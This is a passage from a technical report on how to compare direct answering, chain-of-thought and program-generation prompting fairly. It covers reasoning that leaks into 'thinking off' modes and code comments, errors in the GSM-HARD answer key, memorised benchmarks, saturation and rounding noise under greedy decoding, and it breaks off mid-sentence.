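| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 63.3% (11,395) | 24.0% (4,062) | 6.7% (1,729) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1% (7,451) | 47.9% (1,365) | 30.2% (775) |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning block empty and then reasoned in the visible response. Its outputs on the AIME24 problems averaged about 4,000 tokens, although every answer on that test is a whole number of at most three digits. They included words such as "wait" and "hmm", which never appeared in the older model's outputs. The researchers also had another model check the outputs of three Qwen3 models with thinking off, and it classified 92% to 100% of them as containing reasoning.

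The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that the model disobeys instructions, because in the example the paper prints, the prompt itself asks for step-by-step reasoning and so conflicts with the switch. The older model's outputs ran to 700 tokens or more, so they were not direct answers either. The table does show that "thinking off" is a different condition from direct answering. Someone who took the 82.9% on MATH500 as a direct-answering score would conclude that written steps add only 10 points.

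*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) similarly reports that hybrid models respond only partly to the control word, and describes their no-thinking setting as a softened form of thinking.

Further training can unintentionally move the boundary. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied three hybrid models after further training entirely with thinking off. The models' scores on 120 competition problems mostly rose. The gains could mean that the models got better at answering without their thinking mode, or that they began to do their usual thinking in the visible response.

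To separate the two, Liu and Honavar recorded the activations inside each original model, the numbers its layers pass along as it writes. They averaged these with thinking on and with thinking off, and used the difference as a direction from one mode to the other. Training had moved most of the improved models along this direction. When they reversed the shift while the trained models were answering, nine versions whose scores had improved lost between 42% and 79% of their improvement, with an average of 54.5%. Shifting the activations by the same amount in a random direction had almost no effect, so the loss was not simply damage from interfering with the model.

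*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the prompts for the two modes may differ by only a few tokens. Comparing two models with thinking off may therefore mainly show which one leaks more thinking.

### When a model told to write code reasons in the comments

The program condition leaks through comments. A model can solve the whole problem there in ordinary language and finish with a line of code that only states the result. For the bakery problem, the output might look like this:

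```
# 200 loaves minus 93 and 39 leaves 68
# the store returned 6, so 68 + 6 = 74
answer = 74
```

This program is valid and returns the right number, but the model did the arithmetic. Marking software would still count it as a success for program generation.

Chen and colleagues had this problem with their zero-shot prompts, which gave the model no example of a proper program. Before the softmax, they subtracted 2 from the model's score for the # token, which starts a comment. This divides the token's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A probability of 50% falls to about 12%, and one of 90% falls to about 55%, so in the second case greedy decoding would still start a comment. Chen and colleagues chose −2 after preliminary tests and reported that the change greatly improved their results.

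The bias is also tuning that only the program condition received. To compare the three prompts fairly, an evaluator would look for similar small corrections to the other two, or report the program score with and without the bias.

Programs can contain comments as long as the code does the calculation. Gao and colleagues deliberately put comments in some of their exemplars, but left them out for the mathematics problems after finding that they brought no further benefit. If a program stores 200, 93, 39 and 6 in variables and combines them, the interpreter has done the calculation, whatever the comments contain. Software can flag programs whose last line assigns a plain number and whose earlier lines compute nothing. A simple constant is occasionally legitimate, for instance when the question asks for a number that already appears in the text.

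Chain-of-thought outputs can also fail to follow the prompt. A model may state its answer in the first line and then justify it. This is effectively a direct answer, because the explanation comes too late to affect it. A model with access to a code tool may also run a calculation in the middle of its prose, so the tool should be off in this condition.

### Checking the outputs

Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 datasets with greedy decoding, and their procedure is a good example to follow for the direct condition. Their direct prompts used wording such as "immediately generate the answer". They recorded where the answer appeared in each output to check that it came early under the direct prompts. They adjusted the prompts where necessary, and they adapted the answer-extraction software to each model and dataset so that it failed on few outputs.

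The position of the answer is a better check of whether the model answered directly than the total length of the output. An output that begins with "74" is a direct answer even if a paragraph of explanation follows. An output of only 30 tokens may contain a complete solution before the final "74".

Counting words that signal reasoning, such as "wait", is easy but less reliable. Liu and Honavar divided the number of these markers in an output by its number of tokens, and this density rose with accuracy across their trained models. But a model can work through a problem without using such words. In one experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, a model trained to answer with thinking on or off averaged 854 tokens per AIME24 problem with thinking off, yet used only one such word in all those outputs.

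A stricter method is to prevent the model from writing out reasoning steps. The experimenter can limit the output to a few tokens, start the response with "The answer is" so the model must continue from there, or use software that permits only certain tokens, such as the letters A to D. A token limit must leave room for the whole answer. In Sprague and colleagues' example, 1854 takes two tokens, "185" and "4", so a one-token limit would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Padding the output with filler tokens would defeat the purpose, since they also give the model extra computation before it answers.

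A model may fail to follow a strict format even when it can answer the question. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tried to rule this out for Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi scored 79% on SST-2 and 96% on mathematics with a chain of thought, but only 3% and 2% with a direct prompt. The researchers then tried three increasingly strict direct prompts, the last a system message requiring exactly one word, and Kimi scored 0% with all three. They concluded that the format was not the problem and that the model cannot produce correct answers without reasoning through its steps.

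The SST-2 result doesn't support that conclusion. The task has two possible answers, positive and negative, so random guessing would get about half right. A score of 0% suggests that the marking software found no usable answers. Perhaps the outputs were empty, or the model began to reason and reached the output limit before answering. If all three prompts produced unusable outputs, they didn't independently test the model's ability. Experimenters should check the raw outputs before interpreting a score well below chance.

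When a reasoning model hides its reasoning, the visible output doesn't show whether it answered directly, because the model may have generated thousands of hidden tokens before answering "74". Even with reasoning turned off, the experimenter should check the number of reasoning tokens the provider reports. A model whose reasoning cannot be turned off is unsuitable for the direct condition.

Even careful checks will leave a few outputs that broke the rules. Deleting them can bias the result, because a model may break the rules more often on hard questions, and removing those questions would raise the direct score. It is better to keep all the questions in the main score, report the share of outputs that broke the rules in each condition, and show separately how the result changes without them.

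### Asking for steps, asking for none, and not asking

In *Prompting Science Report 2*, a study from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tried the usual prompts on models that already reason by default. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question repeatedly because a model's answers can vary. In one prompt they told the model to answer directly, in another they told it to think step by step, and in a default prompt they gave neither instruction.

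Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by roughly 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 for GPT-4o mini. The gain over the default prompt was smaller because several of the models wrote out steps without being asked. Someone who compared only the step-by-step and default prompts might have concluded that written steps hardly matter, because both conditions included them.

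The repeated trials also showed that step-by-step prompting could raise a model's average score while making it less consistent, so that it sometimes missed questions it otherwise got right.

The step-by-step prompt had little effect on the reasoning models' scores. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3. The instruction also made the models slower, so users got little or no benefit for the extra wait. As described above, though, these models can reason internally before responding whichever prompt they get. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding an instruction and doesn't show how the models would do with no steps at all.

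### How far direct answering goes

*Think Fast* (June 2026) addressed that question with the fullest measurement of direct answering so far, covering 14 models and 43 benchmarks. It expresses results as a time horizon, which makes it possible to combine benchmarks of very different difficulty.

A time horizon relates a model's success to the time that people need for the same task. In the usual calculation, which the evaluation group METR introduced in 2025 for longer tasks, researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

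$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the value of $t$ at which the probability of success is one half. For example, with a horizon of three minutes and $\beta = 1$, the model would succeed on 75% of one-minute tasks and 20% of twelve-minute tasks.

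*Think Fast* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes without written steps. It also estimates that the direct-answering horizon has been doubling about every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 4.5 at the fast end of that interval and about 1.4 at the slow end, so the data support steady growth much better than they support any particular forecast.

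The paper calls its figure a lower bound. It makes sense to read direct scores in general this way, because they measure only how a model did with the prompts someone tried, and a better prompt might have raised them. Format failures also lower the scores.

A model can sometimes answer directly with much higher accuracy than an ordinary direct prompt produces. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report that over 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% with a direct prompt and 69% with a chain of thought, while Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 52% and 77%. When they adjusted each model's internal state once, just before it began to respond to the direct prompt, accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, above the chain-of-thought scores.

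They built a separate adjustment for each question, though, using internal states they had already sorted by whether they led to the correct answer, so the method can't be used on a question whose answer is unknown. The responses were also short rather than immediate, about a tenth as long as the chains of thought. The 85% is therefore not strictly a direct-answering score, but it suggests that the model can score above 46% with few or no written steps.

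If the model used written or hidden steps before giving some of the answers used to calculate a time horizon, this leakage would instead make the horizon too long, and it would no longer be a lower bound on what the model can do without those steps.

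## Choosing a benchmark and checking its answer key

The choice of benchmark can determine which prompting method does best. With Codex, PAL led chain-of-thought prompting by 6.4 points on GSM8K and by 38.1 on GSM-HARD, although the two benchmarks differ in only one number per question. An evaluator could therefore favor programs by choosing GSM-HARD, or direct answering by choosing SingleOp, where direct answers beat chains of thought.

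A faulty answer key can also bias the result, and this is harder to notice. GSM-HARD is a good case to study because the paper that proposed PAL also introduced this benchmark and used PAL to work out most of the answers.

### How GSM-HARD got its answers

Gao and colleagues drew each new number at random, with up to seven digits. Simple pattern matching could insert the numbers, but all 1,319 questions then needed new answers, and calculating those by hand would have taken too much work.

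About 96% of the answer key came from PAL's programs. PAL had solved 71% of the original questions, and for these the researchers put the new number into the existing program and ran it again. For the rest, they sampled more programs at a temperature of 0.7 until one gave the correct original answer, then changed the number in the same way. After 100 rounds, 50 questions remained, which they answered by hand.

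Their example is a question about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23 in a variable and subtracts 15. If she has $15,687 instead, changing that one value gives the new answer, $15,672. (The paper's text actually puts 15,678 into the program, with two digits swapped. This is presumably just a typing error, but in a real key it would make the answer wrong by $9.)

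The method assumes that a program is correct if it gives the right answer to the original question, but an incorrect program can also do this by chance. Suppose a shop has 2 boxes with 2 pens in each, and the program adds the numbers instead of multiplying them. It returns 4, which is correct. If the number of boxes is changed to 3,000,000, the same program returns 3,000,002, and this goes into the answer key instead of 6,000,000.

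An error like this favours PAL. When the same model gets the new question, it may well write the same faulty program and match the faulty key, while a chain of thought that correctly reaches 6,000,000 is marked wrong. The risk is greatest for the resampled programs, because a model that gets up to 100 tries has more chances to reach the right number with faulty reasoning.

Gao and colleagues knew of this risk. They inspected 25 programs by hand and found all of them correct. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 11% of the programs were faulty, a random sample of 25 would still contain no faulty ones about one time in twenty. They also describe the check before the resampling, so it may not have covered the resampled programs.

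### Wrong keys and impossible answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that introduced PoT, examined the answer key more closely in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*. They had trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model, on solutions that mix prose with code. It scored 70.3% on GSM8K but only 54.8% on GSM-HARD, a surprising drop given that an interpreter does the model's arithmetic.

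They found two causes. The first was that some of the new questions have no sensible answer. One GSM8K question describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, 12 of them red, and asks how many are yellow. The GSM-HARD version changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738 but keeps the total at 75, so following the original steps gives −46,593,607 yellow cars. Other questions ask for a number of objects, but the answer comes out as a fraction.

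The GSM-HARD key records the raw result. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that a sensible final answer would round a fraction or drop a minus sign. When they compared their model's raw results with the key, its accuracy rose to 63.3%.

This convention suits PAL, which submits whatever the interpreter returns. A model writing prose may lose the point by rounding its answer or replying that the question makes no sense. Codex doesn't seem to have done either often, at least in the examples Gao and colleagues print. On the rink question it answered −55,828,829 without comment and lost the point because its arithmetic was wrong.

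The second cause was errors in the key. Chen, Chen and colleagues reviewed the first 50 questions that their model missed and found that the key was wrong for 25. In these cases the number had changed in the question but not in the program, so the program returned an out-of-date answer. This could happen if, for instance, a question mentions a 5% discount and the program contains 0.95, since a search for the number 5 would find nothing to replace.

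If the answer key was wrong for half of all the questions the model missed, about 18% of the GSM-HARD key is wrong. This estimate is rough because it relies on only fifty questions, and a reasonable range would be 13% to 24%. Chen, Chen and colleagues concluded that the errors in the key were enough to explain the rest of the drop, and that GSM-HARD "is not really hard".

### How much of PAL's lead the key could explain

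The out-of-date answers don't favour PAL. If the model writes a correct program for the new question, its answer will not match the old result, and neither will a correct chain of thought. When a share $e$ of the keys is wrong in this way, and the errors are unrelated to difficulty, a strategy with true accuracy $A$ gets a measured score of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)A$$

The gap between two strategies shrinks by the same factor. With $e = 0.18$, PAL's score of 61.2% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 75%, and the chain-of-thought score of 23.1% to about 28%, so PAL's lead would be 46 points instead of 38. The 75% is also close to PAL's 72.0% on GSM8K, as one would expect if larger numbers made no difference to the programs.

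Impossible answers and programs that matched the answer key by luck could have inflated the lead. The audit provides little evidence about these lucky matches. It covered only questions that a program-writing model had missed, so it could not reveal a wrong key that the model had matched by making the same mistake.

PAL would stay ahead even after a generous allowance for both. Suppose that 11% of the keys came from lucky programs, that PAL repeated all of those mistakes, and that chain of thought would have got about a quarter of those questions right under a correct key. This would overstate PAL's lead by about 14 points. Suppose also that chain of thought lost 8.5 points, as much as the Code Llama model did, by giving sensible answers to impossible questions, and that PAL lost none. PAL's lead would then be about 16 points.

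In 16 of the 25 pairs of solutions compared earlier, the reasoning stayed nearly the same when the numbers were larger. This also suggests that much of the lead is real, because a model that plans correctly but multiplies incorrectly will fail under any correct key. But the 16 is not a count of arithmetic errors, since the 25 pairs were a random sample of solutions, not of failures. In one of the 16, a chef buys 200 pounds of onions at $409,201 a pound, and the model correctly answered $81,840,200.

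In at least one of the other nine pairs, the model changed its plan. The question takes $2 off each of three $18 baskets of red food. With small numbers, the model correctly subtracted 3 × 2. When the price of a different basket rose to $9,412,763, it subtracted 18 × 2 instead. It also got the multiplication wrong, but an interpreter would have fixed only that second error.

### The same experiment with a cleaner key

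Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the test of large numbers with better controls. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and left out any that involved division or fractions. They generated 50 versions of each question at six levels of number size. At level 1 each new number has as many digits as the original, and at level 6 the numbers run from one million to ten million. No answer or intermediate result can be negative. Where an answer comes from multiplication, they enlarged only one factor to keep the result manageable.

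They also separated two kinds of error. When a chain of thought ended in a wrong answer, GPT-4o translated its reasoning into Python, and an interpreter ran the code. If the code produced the correct answer, they classified the error as non-logical, meaning a slip in arithmetic or in copying a number. Otherwise they classified it as logical. They gave GPT-4o the numbers from the question but not the question itself, because it tended to repair faulty reasoning when it had the full text. In a manual check of 200 responses, the method had classified 197 correctly.

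The table gives the error rates in percent for six of the ten models.

| Model | Logical, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Non-logical, level 1 | Non-logical, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

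GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by about 42 points from level 1 to level 6, and 38 of those points came from non-logical errors. This supports Gao and colleagues' explanation of GSM-HARD, that large numbers mostly cause arithmetic errors. Large numbers also disrupt weaker models' planning, by as much as 14 points for Gemma 2 2B, and an interpreter can't directly correct planning errors.

Shrestha and colleagues tested the reasoning model o3-mini on only 100 questions per level, and it made hardly any more errors as the numbers grew. Its average response grew from 288 tokens at level 1 to 580 at level 6. Some of the increase comes from the longer numbers, but the model probably also wrote out more of the arithmetic.

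Shrestha and colleagues tested only chains of thought, so their non-logical error rate gives only a prediction for programs. An interpreter could add roughly that many points if the model planned equally well in code.

### Errors in ordinary benchmarks

Benchmarks that people wrote and answered by hand have faults too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models questions from fifteen benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed or relabelled 27 of 300 GSM8K questions and 30 of 300 SVAMP questions. The PAL and PoT papers used both benchmarks.

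One SVAMP question has a wrong answer key: it mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the keyed answer is 2. Other questions are badly written, such as one in GSM8K where a farmer with ten stalls divides his new cows among "the twenty stalls". In GSM8K, 26 of the 27 faulty questions were badly written and only one had a wrong key. A model can often answer a badly written question as intended, so the faults may affect fewer than 9% of its answers.

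A few faulty questions matter when scores are high. In Kutakh's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, chain of thought beat PAL by only seven questions in 1,000. If 2% of the questions were faulty, those 20 could easily produce or hide a difference of that size, particularly if the model interpreted an ambiguous question one way in prose and another in code.

Vendrow and colleagues point out that their count is a lower bound, because they did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with a faulty key. They also used chain-of-thought prompting for every model except the reasoning models. For a comparison of strategies, it would be better to inspect every question that any of the three strategies missed, plus a random sample of the questions all three got right. The person checking should not know which strategy gave which answer.

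Code can be used to compute the answer key as long as it doesn't come from one of the methods being compared. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 100 GSM8K questions and annotated them with conditions that the numbers must meet, such as divisibility where the answer has to be whole. They checked ten generated questions per template by hand, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Chen, Chen and colleagues proposed a more automatic method, but it still uses programs written by models. It changes the numbers in several different programs for the same question, and keeps the new question only if all the programs agree and the answer isn't negative. Requiring agreement makes it less likely that the key comes from a program that was right only by luck, though several programs can misread a question in the same way.

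### Memorised questions

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its test questions may be in the training data of later models. A model that has memorised a question can score a point without solving it.

To measure this, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new questions written by people in the style of GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Annotators shown four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved about as many problems from one set as from the other. If a model does clearly worse on GSM1k, a difference in difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

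Some models, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on the new GSM1k questions. Leading models showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new questions, so memorisation alone does not explain its score. Zhang and colleagues initially kept the questions private but promised to publish them by June 2025, so testing newer models requires another new set.

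Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in the original questions but kept the rest of the wording. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% on the 100 originals to 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. The evidence for a general drop is weaker than it looks, because they tested for significance as if the score on the 100 originals were exact. They concede that the drops are not significant under a different test that other researchers prefer.

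Neither study ran direct answering or programs, so neither measured which strategy gains most from memorisation. Part of the answer is arithmetic. If a strategy has accuracy $A$ without memorisation, and the model can recall the answers to a share $m$ of the questions, its score becomes

$$A + m(1-A)$$

With $m = 0.1$, a strategy that would otherwise score 20% gains 8 points, and one that would otherwise score 70% gains 3. If all three prompts drew out memorised answers equally well, direct answering would gain the most, because it would otherwise get the most questions wrong.

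Leaked benchmark data probably doesn't help all three prompting methods equally, because a model recalls text in the form in which it learned it. If a benchmark has leaked as questions with bare answers, a direct prompt calls for exactly the text that followed the question in the training data. GSM8K comes with worked solutions in prose, so a model that has memorised one will tend to continue the question with the steps, as a chain-of-thought prompt requires. Leakage may therefore raise chain-of-thought scores on GSM8K more than direct-answer scores, even though chain of thought has less room to improve.

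Leaked reasoning steps might raise a model's score even if the test questions themselves did not leak. A version of Mistral trained with a reward for correct steps had one of the largest drops on GSM1k, but it did not assign especially high probability to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model gained information about the correct chains of reasoning through the reward.

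Program generation should benefit least when a model has been trained on prose solutions to a benchmark's problems, but this difference is shrinking as researchers also train models on programs that solve the same problems. For example, Chen, Chen and colleagues sampled 400 solutions with code for each GSM8K training question.

Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer useless, but a memorised plan still works, particularly in a program, where the interpreter recalculates everything. A fair test would run all three strategies on the original questions and on new versions, and compare the drops. Kutakh did this for two of them. Chain of thought lost 1.3 points and PAL lost 1.7, which is too small a difference to favour either. (GSM-HARD would be a poor choice for this test. Where its key is out of date, it may still contain the original GSM8K answer and so reward a model for remembering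 it.)

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the models or methods being compared. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) reported scores between 94.2% and 95.2% for four OpenAI models on the full GSM8K test set. By early 2025, according to Vendrow and colleagues, some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores for their new models. Even a small model can now score this high, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with 97.9%.

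Parts of BIG-Bench Hard are also saturated. Vendrow and colleagues included its Object Counting task among their saturated benchmarks, and PAL had already reached 96.7% on it with Codex in 2022. A newer model that writes programs can improve on that score by at most 3.3 points.

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the prompting strategy as well as the model. GPT-4o scored 58.8% on GSM8K with direct answers and 95.8% with a chain of thought, so the benchmark could still measure how much written steps helped that model, but it left little room to measure any further gain from an interpreter.

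Larger numbers restore some of the room for programs to improve on weaker models' arithmetic. In Shrestha and colleagues' results at level 6, a perfect interpreter could have corrected up to 69% of Llama 3.2 3B's answers, about 5% of GPT-4o's and none of o3-mini's. To find a difference between chain-of-thought and program generation in strong reasoning models, an evaluator needs problems with longer calculations, not just larger numbers in the same grade-school problems.

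Harder benchmarks exist, but their standard rules often mix the strategies. FrontierMath has 338 research-level mathematics problems, nearly all of them private, which reduces the risk of leaks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model may reason in prose, run Python repeatedly within a limit of a million tokens, and submit its answer as a Python function. The score doesn't show how much the code contributed. To create a chain-of-thought condition, an evaluator would have to turn off the Python tool and also require a function that only returns a finished answer, because the submitted function can itself run calculations for up to 30 seconds.

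FrontierMath also contained errors, even though experts wrote and reviewed its problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

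## What greedy decoding fixes and what it leaves to chance

Even with a sound benchmark and three matched prompts, the evaluator has to decide how the model picks each token. Most of the comparisons described so far used greedy decoding, partly because it takes less compute than sampling many outputs. Running the 1,319 GSM8K questions under three strategies takes 3,957 outputs with greedy decoding and 158,280 with 40 sampled outputs per question.

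Greedy decoding also removes one source of luck. If a model solves a question in 70% of sampled attempts, whether it gets that question right in a single sampled run depends partly on chance. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so in principle anyone who repeats the run should get the same outputs and the same score. On the *Temperature* page of its language model documentation, Cohere tells users that a temperature of 0 will always give the same output.

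In practice it often doesn't.

### How rounding changes the chosen token

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrated this with a format that keeps only three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer stores it as 1250.

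With rounding, the order of additions can change the sum. If we add 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right, again with three significant digits, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the second 4 is lost the same way. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The total in BF16 depends on whether the two small numbers are added first, but in FP32 it is the same either way.

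A model adds up thousands of products to compute each token's score, and the order of these additions depends on how busy the server is. The server processes requests from several users together in a batch. Each core of the graphics chip (GPU) can do a whole sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals. The order of additions for the same prompt can therefore change from one run to the next, and the user can't control this. The type and number of GPUs can also change the order.

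Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads, a common explanation. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, because a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and get identical results. The result changes when the batch size changes. This helps evaluators, who can hold the batch size constant.

The differences in probability between runs are small and usually have no effect, because the most probable token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the rest of each output depended on that choice.

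Thinking Machines Lab tested how much responses vary at temperature 0 by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, at the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

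### Twelve ways of running the same test

A biography can vary in wording without becoming wrong. To test whether benchmark scores also vary, Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. The prompts and the models' weights stayed the same.

The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points.

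| Model | AIME24, BF16 | AIME24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The variation of up to 9% given in the paper's abstract is the largest standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst set-ups. For twelve results to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart, which is more than many of the differences between strategies in this report.

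Much of this comes from the size of the test. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If a fair coin decided every problem, the standard deviation would be about 9.1 points. An estimate from twelve runs is also rough, so the model's true standard deviation may well be lower. The same model's standard deviation was only about one point on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

FP32 removed nearly all the variation. On MATH500, only 2.2% of this model's outputs differed between set-ups in FP32, compared with more than 90% in BF16. FP16, a 16-bit format with somewhat more precision than BF16, usually reduced the variation, but not always. For the Llama-based reasoning model on AIME24, the standard deviation was 6.00 with FP16, higher than with BF16.

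### Longer outputs have more noise

A model that writes more tokens has more chances to reach a near-tie. If each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of changing between two runs, the probability that an output of $n$ tokens changes somewhere is

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\epsilon$ is 0.001. A direct answer of 4 tokens then has a 0.4% chance of changing, a program of 100 tokens about 10%, and a chain of thought of 284 tokens about 25%. An output of 5,000 tokens, a modest length for a reasoning model on a competition problem, will almost certainly change somewhere.

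Small numerical differences are also more likely to change which token a reasoning model picks at each step. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens often had very similar probabilities in these models' outputs, perhaps because there are many equally good ways to continue a long train of thought.

A changed output can still reach the same answer. More than 90% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's outputs on MATH500 changed, but its score moved by only about a point. In a program, a flipped token may just rename a variable, which doesn't affect the result. The final answers should therefore be least noisy for direct answering, but we can't tell from theory alone whether programs or chains of thought are noisier.

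When Gao and colleagues changed the order of the exemplars in their PAL experiment, which disturbs the model much more than rounding does, PAL's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, compared with 1.10 for chain-of-thought prompting. PAL varied less on six of the eight benchmarks, but not on GSM-HARD, where its standard deviation was 0.91, compared with 0.49 for chain-of-thought. Three runs per benchmark are too few to conclude much beyond the fact that the noise can differ between strategies.

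Comparisons of token use are affected as well. On AIME24 in BF16, the length of the Qwen-based reasoning model's response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the twelve set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, it was 211 tokens. A reported saving of a few thousand tokens from using programs instead of a reasoning model's prose is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much response length varies when only the hardware changes.

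### The most probable first token

If the evaluator removes all the rounding noise, greedy decoding gives the same output every time, but another output the model could have written may be better.

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, showed how much can depend on the first token. They gave models a question followed by "A:", with no exemplars and no instruction to reason. They then used greedy decoding to continue from each of the ten most probable first tokens, which gave ten outputs per question.

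In one GSM8K question, Kylar buys 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second one costs 60% of that. The greedy output from PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, was just "$60.00". Several of the other outputs also gave 60. The output that started from the tenth most probable token began with "We", worked through the discount step by step, and reached the correct answer of $64.

To choose among the ten outputs without knowing the answer, Wang and Zhou measured how sure the model was of the answer tokens in each:

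$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the two most probable tokens at each position. For the question about Kylar's glasses, $\Delta$ was 0.029 for the greedy answer and 0.994 for the answer with worked steps. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the output with the highest $\Delta$ contained written steps.

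This method, called CoT-decoding, raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, and that of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 9.9% to 25.1%. With ordinary random sampling and a majority vote over ten outputs, the two models scored only 40.6% and 12.9%, because most of the samples still began with an immediate answer.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable complete text because it chooses one token at a time, but that was not the problem here. On the first 100 questions, picking the most probable of the ten outputs gave 37% accuracy, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for picking by $\Delta$.

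Most of the outputs chosen to reach 63.2% contain steps, and the method needs ten outputs where greedy decoding needs one, so the figure is not a better score for direct answering. The result matters more for comparisons that include a bare question as a condition. With such a prompt, a single token can determine whether the model answers directly or writes a chain of thought. Greedy decoding leads to the same kind of response across many questions, so the score mostly measures which kind the model tends to start with. A direct prompt that enforces an immediate answer avoids this ambiguity.

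### Voting over many solutions

In self-consistency, Wang and colleagues sampled many chains of thought per question, typically 40 at a temperature such as 0.7, and took the most common answer.

In one of the paper's examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he travels between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different steps.

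Voting helps because there are usually several ways to reach a right answer, whereas wrong solutions tend to go wrong in different places. If $r$ is a chain of thought and $a$ a final answer, the total probability of that answer to a question $q$ is

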